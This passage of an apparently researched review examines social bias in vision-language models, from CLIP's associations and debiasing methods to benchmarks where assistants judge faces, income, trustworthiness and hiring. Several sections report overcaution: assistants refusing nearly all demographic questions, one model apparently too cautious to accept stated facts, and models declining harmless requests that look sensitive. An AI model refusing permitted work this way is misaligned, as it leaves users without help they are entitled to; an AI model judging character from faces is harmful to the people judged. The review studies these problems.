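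Collecting images whose alt-text contains the words of interest would provide enough examples with a smaller pool. Trhlik and colleagues similarly recommend using small language models to find promising methods and larger ones to confirm them. The images would also need visible faces, since a model can hardly learn to associate "trustworthy" with smiles if the faces are blurred. They are blurred in CommonPool, from which Nguyen and colleagues drew their images.

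## Whether associations carry over into later tasks

Cleaner captions can change how a system treats people only if CLIP's associations carry over into the systems that developers build on it. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether they do. In one, CLIP's associations closely predicted search results. In the other, researchers joined different CLIP encoders to a language model and found no reliable link between the encoders' biases and those of the finished assistants.

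### From association to search results

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two OpenAI CLIP models and BLIP-2 on faces from six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. They expanded the Chicago portraits by blending faces within each group, then drew 1,000 images per group.

1. For each image, they calculated how much closer it lay to the 25 most pleasant words in a rated dictionary than to the 25 most unpleasant. Each word stood in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy."
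2. They had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to the image, out of sentences built from about 20,000 words, and averaged the pleasantness ratings of the words retrieved.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two results across the 1,000 images.

The average across 114 such analyses, some with pictures as the query and some with text, was 0.83. Of these, 42 were baselines that checked, for example, whether pictures people find pleasant retrieve pleasant words. Leaving them out changes little, since the averages for the four kinds of bias test range from 0.78 to 0.91, with a mean of 0.82.

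The correlation compares images within one group, so it would be just as high if the model treated all six groups alike. Differences between groups appear in the association scores. Black women had the most negative average (-1.43) and Asian women the most positive (1.21). These scores are standardised, so they give the order of the groups but not the size of the differences. The order is also not settled, because in Ghate's comparison of 131 CLIP models, photographs of African Americans were on average closer to the pleasant words than those of European Americans.

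Both measurements use the same cosine similarities, so part of the correlation is arithmetic. If an image lies closer to "happy" than to "cruel", the search will rank "happy" higher. Ghate and colleagues argue that the link can't be trivial because its strength differs by group. When BLIP-2 used phrases for a group to search for pictures, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. They suggest that the model learned less about Black and Asian men because English texts mention them less often.

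The reply shows that arithmetic alone doesn't determine the result, but the two measurements are still not independent. A correlation can also fall because the phrases for one group have similar association scores, so that small errors change their order. The remaining finding, that 50 words predict fairly well how pleasant the top 500 results will be, is useful but narrow. Even that test is unnecessary for a photo search on the word "trustworthy", because the search ranks pictures by their similarity to the word and there is no later step in which the association could get lost.

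### Ten encoders and one language model

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built ten assistants in the same way except for the image encoder. They chose the encoders from 29 public CLIP models trained on LAION data, picking ten with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They joined each encoder to the same language model, Phi-3, and kept both frozen. They trained only a small connecting network, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions about images.

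To measure bias in the original CLIP models, the researchers compared how often each model found the right caption for different groups. They also checked how unevenly groups appeared among the top 1,000 faces for descriptions that didn't mention a group. For the finished assistants, they compared answer accuracy and caption quality across groups, and measured how strongly answers and captions depended on the gender or skin tone of the person shown.

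None of the 28 correlations between bias in the CLIP models and bias in the assistants built on them was significant. The strongest, 0.61 with a p-value of 0.06, linked ethnic bias in the CLIP models to skin-tone bias in the assistants. Most of the others were weak. A CLIP model that did better on lighter-skinned people didn't reliably produce an assistant with the same bias.

Ten models give little statistical power. A rank correlation across ten items has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about three times in ten. The 28 comparisons are more informative together, because about eight of them should have been significant if the true correlation were 0.5 in each. However, they share the same ten models, so they are not independent tests. The results count against a strong link on every measure,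 but a moderate link on some of them could easily have gone undetected.

The bias scores were also unstable. When Ramos and colleagues sorted pictures into groups by content, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. A score that depends this much on the choice of pictures can hardly correlate strongly with anything measured on other pictures.

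A more basic limit is that a correlation across encoders reflects only how they differ. If all ten had learned from LAION to place Middle Eastern men equally close to "terrorist", every assistant could inherit the association and the correlation would still be zero. The study included no encoder trained on rewritten captions, which might differ from these ten far more than they differ from one another. It also didn't test judgments of character.

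### Did the encoders converge?

Ramos and colleagues argue that the link is missing because training each connector to suit the same frozen language model makes the ten encoders nearly alike. To check, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures in a test set, separately for each encoder. They then compared these lists between encoders, again by cosine similarity. The average similarity between encoders was 0.940 before training and 0.994 when they repeated the calculation on the connectors' output. They conclude that the original bias becomes largely irrelevant.

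The measure can't carry that conclusion. Two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity whenever the numbers vary little, even if the lists disagree about which pictures are alike. For two long, unrelated lists with the same mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

With an invented mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.125, this comes to 0.94. If a connector squeezed all pictures closer together, so that the mean rose to 0.9 and the standard deviation fell to 0.07, it would rise to 0.994. Compression alone could therefore produce the whole increase. The language model could still detect and magnify the small differences that remain. Comparing the lists by correlation, which ignores their means and spreads, would show whether the encoders came to agree.

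Real convergence wouldn't prove that the bias had gone, either. Ten encoders that end up alike may share one bias.

### Direct use and further training

The two studies are compatible because they examine different uses of CLIP. A search compares the embeddings directly, so their associations carry over into the results. An assistant passes the embeddings through a connector and a language model that have had further training, which can hide or replace an association. How much of the association remains probably depends on that training. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision models kept their original bias only when the further training used scarce or biased data.

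Research on text models shows a similar split. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reviews experiments in which bias mostly failed to carry over when developers trained a language model further for a task, but reports that bias does carry over when people adapt the model only by prompting it. Some of the work it reviews attributes the lack of carryover after further training to mismatched measures. The same could be true of CLIP, since how well a model finds the right caption for different groups has little to do with how well it later answers questions about them.

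An association can also persist without showing in the answers. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four open assistants pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. They checked at each layer of the language model whether the parts of the image lay closer to words for men or words for women. For florists and hairdressers, the parts lay closer to words for women in the middle layers. This lean shrank or reversed by the last layer, and the assistants mostly guessed "male" when they had to choose.

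The hidden association still had some effect on the answers. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed the difference between male and female from the middle layers, the assistants answered "female" less often. An auditor who saw only the answers would have missed this association.

### What the language model brings

A language model has learned how people use "trustworthy" and "criminal" from books, news and conversations before it receives its first image. An assistant could therefore judge a photograph in two steps. The image encoder passes on visible features, such as a suit, a smile or apparent race, and the language model adds the judgments that writers attach to people with those features. Rewriting image captions doesn't change the second step, and it might even help the first, since plainer captions teach the encoder more about what is visible.

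A model can learn a good deal about appearances from text alone. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) examines the visual knowledge that language models acquire before any training on images, and warns that this knowledge could include harmful visual stereotypes. Lehr and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had learned its impressions of faces this way.

Comparisons of text and image versions suggest that both text and images contribute to bias. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) had models write stories after being given information about the user. The text-only model Qwen2.5-7B, which received a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman", had a gender bias score of 21.43. The version that takes images scored 27.32 when a picture supplied the same information. Much of the bias evidently arises without an image. The difference of about 6 points could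 come from the training on images, or from a picture being a subtler cue than a sentence.

In *Edu-MMBias* (2026), GPT-4o showed almost no bias when it read descriptions of people, but clear bias over race, social class and health when it saw pictures. The paper explains that pictures bypass safety training that works on text. If so, the model could still have learned the stereotypes from text, and the result need not be evidence against the language route.

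Retraining one part of a model at a time gives more direct evidence. Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, trained either the image side or the text side on examples that contradict gender stereotypes, and froze the other. They tested how accurately the model identified the gender of people shown at work. The table gives the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women.

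| Model and pictures | Original | Text side retrained | Image side retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one person | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| CLIP, two people | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| PaliGemma2, one person | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| PaliGemma2, two people | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the image encoder is the more biased part of CLIP, and the language side the more biased part of PaliGemma2, a model that writes text about images. The near-tie in PaliGemma2's one-person row is misleading because retraining the language side raised average accuracy from 63% to 99%, while retraining the image side lowered it to 40%, making the model about equally bad at recognising men and women. But the language side has 2.5 billion parameters and the image side has 0.5 billion, so the language side may be easier to correct without being the source of the bias.

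Experiments on assistants' internal layers don't settle the question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the activity of one layer at a time and found that answers were most sensitive to changes in the language layers. But they varied gender only in the question ("Is there a female doctor in the photo?"), not in the picture, which favours that result. In one family of assistants, the image layers mattered more when the question didn't mention an occupation.

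Marin-Llobet and colleagues infer that the gender bias they found with pictures starts in the vision encoder. When they gave an assistant only the name of an occupation, such as "nurse" or "florist", the female lean grew towards the last layers, but when they gave it pictures, the lean collapsed. This shows that the male default isn't simply a copy of what the language model associates with the word. However, the collapse happens in the language model's own layers, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation.

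Unlike Ramos and colleagues, some developers train the image encoder along with the rest of the assistant. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) describes a test that froze LLaVA-NeXT's encoder. The assistant got worse at general tasks, but its tendency to answer from language patterns instead of the image hardly changed.

None of these experiments tested "trustworthy" or "hero", and their results don't show what share of an assistant's judgment comes from captions. But they do suggest that cleaning the captions is unlikely to remove all of that judgment.

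### Editing the features inside a model

Developers can also change the embeddings themselves, whereas the correction by Sun and colleagues changed only the scores of labels. The simplest method removes a direction. Let the columns of a matrix *U* be CLIP's embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". Multiplying a text's embedding by

$$P=I-U(U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

deletes everything in it that a combination of those two embeddings could express.

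This method can delete too much. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *SANER* that an image generator using such embeddings may draw a man when the prompt asks for a female doctor. The same method also made searches for occupations slightly more one-sided. They instead add a small layer that moves the embedding of "A person is eating salad" to a point equally far from the embeddings of the same sentence with "a man" and "a woman". They train the layer to leave texts that state a gender unchanged.

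They tested the layer on face searches that used adjectives such as "smart", which comes close to testing evaluative words. Their skew score is 100 times the natural logarithm of how overrepresented the leading gender is in the top 1,000 faces. It fell from 22.9 to 8.9, which corresponds to that gender's share falling from about 63% to 55%. The improvement can't carry over to assistants such as LLaVA because they don't use CLIP's text encoder.

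Editing only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings can also spoil the match between images and texts. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) call this "over-debiasing" in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*. They found that CLIP's image embeddings linked men with careers, while the clearest biases in its text embeddings concerned race and associations between gender and science. Because the biases differ, deleting the same dimensions from both is unreliable, so they train a module to align the biases before removing them.

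Other researchers look for the parts of an encoder that carry a bias. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied a CLIP model trained on LAION's 2 billion English image-text pairs. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. Its encoder has 384 attention heads, units that each gather information from across the image. The researchers chose four and replaced each one's output with its average over all pictures.

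Disabling the four heads reduced the dependence of predicted occupations on gender from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points. Disabling random heads in the same layers didn't have this effect, so the four heads do carry information about gender. But 95% of the measured bias remained. Results for age were weaker, and Yasser and colleagues warn that disabling a head can shift predictions towards another group instead of making them neutral.

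In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (February 2026), An, Jang and colleagues edited finer features and tested assistants as well as CLIP. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on faces or captions without labels for gender, race or age. They then used labelled data to find features that were active for one group and not for others, set those features to zero, and converted the list back into an embedding. Finally, they mixed the edited embedding with the original.

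The table shows results for different shares of the edited version. "Skew" is the same kind of score as in *SANER*, and accuracy covers ten easy object categories. LLaVA's gender gap is the share of questions, on topics such as a person's skills, where the rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women.

| Edited share | CLIP image side: skew | Accuracy (%) | CLIP text side: skew | Accuracy (%) | LLaVA: gender gap (%) | LLaVA: general score |
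|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5 | 16.7 | 99.1 | 62 | 1,440 |
| 0.4 | 16.2 | 99.0 | 8.7 | 99.1 | 53 | 1,496 |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5 | 7.1 | 98.5 | 50 | 1,454 |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6 | 9.2 | 96.3 | 48 | 1,360 |
| 1.0 | 10.6 | 59.1 | 13.2 | 87.8 | 41 | 1,152 |

An and colleagues recommend a share of 0.6, which reduces the bias with little loss of performance. At full strength, CLIP's image side fails on four in ten easy pictures, and skew on the text side rises again.

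The control experiment weakens the explanation for gender. At a share of 0.6, gender skew was 13.9 after switching off the image encoder's gender features and 14.1 after switching off random features. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, perhaps because this blurs it. For age and race, switching off the relevant features reduced skew more than switching off random ones. Age skew fell to 83.2, compared with 95.8 for random features, and racial skew fell to 55.8, compared with 61.0.

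In the LLaVA experiments, changing the image encoder's output altered how evenly the assistant answered questions about men and women, so what the encoder passes on does affect the assistant's judgments. However, the connector was not retrained on the edited embeddings, and retraining might have undone part of the change.

A layer's sensitivity is a poor guide to whether editing it will reduce bias. Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers of LLaVA one at a time and found a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's sensitivity and the change in bias. Weakening the second most sensitive layer had almost no effect. Weakening image layers seemed to reduce bias a great deal, but they caution that the model may only have picked up less from the images and answered "no" more often.

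Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, instead make the assistant attend more to the image while it answers. They blame gender errors on the language model's learned associations, although they assume this more than they test it. On COCO photographs, LLaVA's score for getting a person's gender right rose from 0.67 to nearly 1. Accuracy on a separate test of recognising objects changed by less than 2 percentage points in all three assistants. The method suits questions that can be answered from the picture. For a word like "trustworthy", closer attention to a portrait could make an assistant rely more on the face.

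## What assistants say about people and what they choose

Early on, developers restricted what assistants say about faces. In 2023 OpenAI tested GPT-4's image input with Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind people. Users wanted to know what the people around them looked like, but OpenAI limited what the app said about faces because of concerns about privacy and bias. Its GPT-4V system card, from the same year, says the model refuses to draw conclusions about people that the picture doesn't support. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped to relax it.

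A refusal shows that a model has learned to refuse that kind of question, but not what it would choose if it had to answer. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked older assistants multiple-choice questions about the income, education, politics and religion of people in 700 photographs. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about 99% to 100% of the time, and the researchers counted each refusal as unbiased. All three responded when asked whether one person earned more or was more educated than another, but they rarely ranked people consistently. GPT-4o ranked none of 70 pairs consistently, and Gemini ranked 7% of pairs consistently for income.

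Neutral descriptions reveal little more about whom the model would trust. When GPT-4o described the same photographs, the words that set each group apart nearly all named visible things, such as "hijab", "tie" and "braids".

### Declining depends on the question

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight assistants with 69 questions about each of 1,505 real photographs of adults. The questions covered hiring, law and healthcare, and 38 were multiple-choice. Some of these stated the relevant facts, such as that a candidate meets all the qualifications, and the sound answer was to follow them. Others asked for something a face can't show, so the sound answer was "Cannot tell". The remaining 31 questions were open-ended, and a language model flagged answers that contained biased opinions.

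*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 assistants to make judgments from appearance alone, such as who is suitable for a job or trustworthy. Another model checked whether each reply avoided stereotyping.

The first three columns of figures in the table are from Khazaie and colleagues. "Unsupported label" is how often an assistant picked an answer other than "Cannot tell" when the face didn't show enough to answer the question. The last column is from Liu and colleagues, who tested five of the same models (InternVL3 in a slightly smaller size).

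| Assistant | Sound choices (%) | Unsupported label (%) | Biased free text (%) | Avoided stereotyping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 6.9 | 1.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 31.9 | 11.2 | 38.6 |
| CogVLM | 62.3 | 30.6 | 21.9 | – |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0 | 82.2 | 19.5 | – |
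| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9 | 99.0 | 14.6 | 50.3 |

Ovis2.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision ranked very differently on the two tests. Ovis2.5 was the most careful model in the first but avoided stereotyping in only 4.5% of cases in the second. Llama had the second-best score of all 16 models in the second test, despite almost never choosing "Cannot tell" in the first. The comparison is loose because the tests use different pictures and questions. A likely explanation is that Ovis2.5 can identify "Cannot tell" as the right answer when it is listed but doesn't decline on its own, while Llama has learned to refuse in free text but not to pick a refusal from a list. An auditor who used only one of these tests would misjudge both models.

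More capable assistants were not reliably better at avoiding stereotypes. Gemini 3 Pro avoided them in 37.8% of cases. It did better on decisions such as whom to hire (48.6%) than on traits such as trustworthiness (27.5%). A version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before it answers scored 12.7%, compared with 38.6% for the ordinary version of the same size.

Equal treatment of groups is a poor measure too. Llama gave unsupported labels to nearly everyone, so its rates differed by only 0.7 percentage points between groups, the smallest gap of the eight. Khazaie and colleagues also point out that when a label is rare, a small gap between groups can still mean a large ratio.

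GPT-5.2's score for sound choices is misleading in the other direction. The model gave few unsupported labels, so most of its mistakes must have been on questions that stated the relevant facts. It may have been too cautious to accept those facts.

### Forced choices between matched faces

A forced choice removes the option to decline, and when the pictures match in dress and setting, those can't explain the result. Fraser and Kiritchenko used generated pictures this way in 2024. Chen and colleagues took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and edited the face in each to make ten versions, a man and a woman for each of five racial appearances. They then showed assistants two versions of the same photograph and asked who earned more, who was more educated, or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.

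For each of the three questions, the researchers showed 2,160 pairs twice, swapping the order the second time. They kept a result only if the model chose the same person both times. This excluded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because of refusals. The share excluded varied more by race for the question about approaching someone than for the other two, so refusals could have distorted that result slightly.

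In comparisons about income, GPT-5 chose the favoured group about 92% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 93% of the time. The models usually chose men over women, often chose White men, and often passed over Black women. In comparisons about whom to approach, GPT-5 chose the favoured group only about 72% of the time and Gemini 68%, and the models usually chose women over men.

As with CLIP's labels, a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a one-sided result. Incomes also do differ between groups, so a model could be guessing from statistics. The question about approaching someone is closer to "trustworthy", and it produced weaker but still clear preferences.

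Chen and colleagues also asked the model to recommend salaries, which can show how large a difference is. They gave it a short biography, an occupation and one of the edited portraits. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary. The racial differences were largest for chief executives and could shrink or reverse for other occupations, so no single prejudice against one group explains them.

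Using matched pictures greatly changes the results for race. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers about salary for their edited pictures with its answers for the ordinary photographs from *VisBias*, measuring how far each group's answers departed from the overall pattern. For Black people, this departure was about 5 times as large with the ordinary photographs as with the edited pictures, and for Middle Eastern people it was 12 times as large. Much of the apparent response to race in ordinary pictures may therefore be a response to clothes and surroundings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can also change a person's apparent age or expression.

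### "Trustworthy" and other traits

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) had assistants choose between words rather than between people. They generated 500 faces, changed one feature at a time, such as glasses, a tattoo or clothing, and asked six open models to choose one word from pairs such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" or "honest" and "fraudulent". The models answered each of the 25 pairs 12 times per picture, with the options in different orders.

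For each pair, the researchers calculated how often the model chose the favourable word for each group, then took the standard deviation of those rates across groups. The standard deviation averaged 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. With only two genders, 0.030 means a difference of about 6 percentage points between men and women. The model chose favourable words less often for elderly people and people with obesity.

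Clothing had the largest effect of any edited feature. This fits the idea that models learn what a "trustworthy" person looks like partly from suits in stock photographs. But the pictures with different clothes showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so some of the effect may come from the wider view. Judgments of wealth and style also changed more than judgments of character, for which clothing is much weaker evidence.

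*VisBias* and *StylisticBias* count answers. Malik and colleagues instead read the probability of "Yes" from the model, which can reveal a leaning even if the model always answers "No". For each group, they calculated the share of 50 negative traits for which the average probability of "Yes" was higher than for people in general in at least one of five wordings. For Middle Eastern faces, this share ranged from 88% to 100% across the five models. It was 62% to 100% for men and 0% to 6% for women.

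These are the same groups that LAION-400M's captions most often link to crime words. The models were less consistent about other racial groups. The share for White faces, for example, was 2% in LLaVA and 98% in BLIP-2. The measure doesn't reflect the size of a difference, and the photographs were not matched, so expressions or dress could explain some of the results.

The choice of traits can also shape the results. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested pairs such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" to see whether attractive people get more positive words. It chose 41 pairs partly because they seemed likely to show such a bias, so the results would probably overstate the bias across traits in general.

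Researchers have studied "hero" less. "Heroic" is one of the positive traits that Malik and colleagues use, and "Suspect" is a possible answer to some legal questions in *FairLens*, but none of these tests requires an assistant to cast people as heroes, villains or criminals.

### Hiring and selection

Real decisions usually involve more information than a face, but the face can still influence a model's judgment. *PopResume* (2026) had assistants score images of résumés with and without a generated profile photograph. It estimated the direct effect of an applicant's demographic group, meaning the effect that doesn't run through the rest of the résumé. Adding the photograph noticeably increased this effect in 8 of 20 evaluation cases.

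The prompt can also encourage a model to judge by appearance. *Edu-MMBias* asks assistants to recommend one of two students with equivalent written records and allows them to answer "Refuse to Recommend". But the sample answer in its prompt recommends a student whose picture "subtly conveys more proactive engagement". A model that gives a similar answer may be copying the expected style. A sample answer of "Refuse to Recommend" could produce very different results.

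### When the words change and the choices don't

Ovis2.5 and GPT-5.2 are the clearest example in these tests of two models that differ much more in their wording than in their choices. They gave unsupported labels at nearly the same rate, 5.4% and 6.9%, but Ovis2.5's free text was biased almost seven times as often. Judged by text alone, GPT-5.2 would seem far more careful, even though the two models' choices differed little.

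Khazaie and colleagues conclude that bias in free text is only loosely linked to performance on the multiple-choice questions. In their figures, models that made more sound choices tended to write less biased text, with a rank correlation of about 0.57. With only eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the data are compatible with a moderate link or none. The two sets of questions also differ, so differences between a model's text and its choices may come from the questions.

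Prompts can easily change a model's wording, as the captioning tests in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* showed. In another task, models had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her" to match the person pictured. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After the model saw eight examples that showed only women, the gap reversed, and the error rate was 27.2 points higher for men.

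The same examples hardly affected how accurately three of the models answered general questions about pictures of men and of women. The gap between the error rates for the two groups changed by at most 1.8 points. The gender of the examples can therefore change a model's pronouns with little effect on its other answers, but these questions had correct answers and didn't ask for opinions about anyone's character.

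Asking the model for a brief explanation with each multiple-choice answer also made little difference to its choices in tests by Chen and colleagues. However, the model had to write the letter of its answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not affect the choice.

### Is safer wording worth having?

For many users, the text is all that an assistant provides. A baseless remark that a visitor looks suspicious could frighten a blind person who asks who is at the door, and could lead them to turn the visitor away. If *FairLens* is a guide, about 122 of every 1,000 free-text answers from Ovis2.5 would be biased, compared with about 18 from GPT-5.2. The lower rate is a benefit even if the two models would make the same choices. A refusal to choose can also change a decision, because an employer whose software answers "Cannot tell" has to look at the applicants' qualifications.

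When a system scores or ranks people, polite language does not protect them from prejudice, and it can make the prejudice harder to notice. An employer who reads that an applicant "looks untrustworthy" may recognize the prejudice, but would see no hint of it in a score of 71 instead of 78. A developer who tests only the text might then approve a system that still treats applicants unequally. Polite wording should therefore count for very little as evidence that such a system is fair.

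Caution can also keep models from answering harmless requests, although this may be avoidable. Liu and colleagues gave the models harmless requests that looked sensitive. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 63.1% of them normally, compared with 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, though the two were almost equally good at avoiding stereotypes. Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between the scores for avoiding bias and answering harmless requests is only about -0.3, so developers don't seem to have to give up much of one for the other, although the researchers describe a clear trade-off.

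### What the results owe to captions

None of these studies isolates the effect of captions, because the assistants also differ in their image encoders, language models, and instruction and safety training, usually all at once. Still, some results suggest which part is responsible.

The form-filling test in *VisBias* suggests that assistants' biased associations can come from the language model. Huang and colleagues gave assistants an image of a partly completed personal form, with text but no photograph, and asked them to fill in the rest. The assistants still linked Asian people to Buddhism, for example, and the researchers found stronger bias than when they asked direct questions. Captions about faces are unlikely to explain these associations, since the form didn't show a face.

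Refusals most likely come from instruction and safety training, since web captions rarely contain them. This training seems to work less well with pictures. When Liu and colleagues replaced the picture and question with one written sentence with the same meaning, 10 of 13 models avoided stereotyping more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 22% to 51%.

Training on human preferences, a common last step, may change a model's statements about a group more than its associations with that group. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this on text-only language models. To measure hidden bias, they gave a model the same message in African American English and in Standard American English and compared the traits it assigned to the writer. To measure open bias, they named the writer's race. Several kinds of preference training barely changed the hidden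 bias but changed the open bias more. The researchers had the resources for only limited training. Meta's much longer training of one of these models did more to flatten the pattern, but it also shifted most traits towards Standard English. The researchers tested one assistant that takes images but didn't train it, so it is unknown whether the same holds for judgments of faces.

Some of the bias passes through the image encoder, where captions have their most direct influence. When An and colleagues edited the encoder's features in the assistant InternVL2, the gender difference in its answers fell by 40% to 50%. But their tests on CLIP suggest that much of this kind of improvement can come from blurring the features in general. Ramos and colleagues compared encoders, but none were trained on cleaner captions, so the comparison doesn't show what such captions would do.
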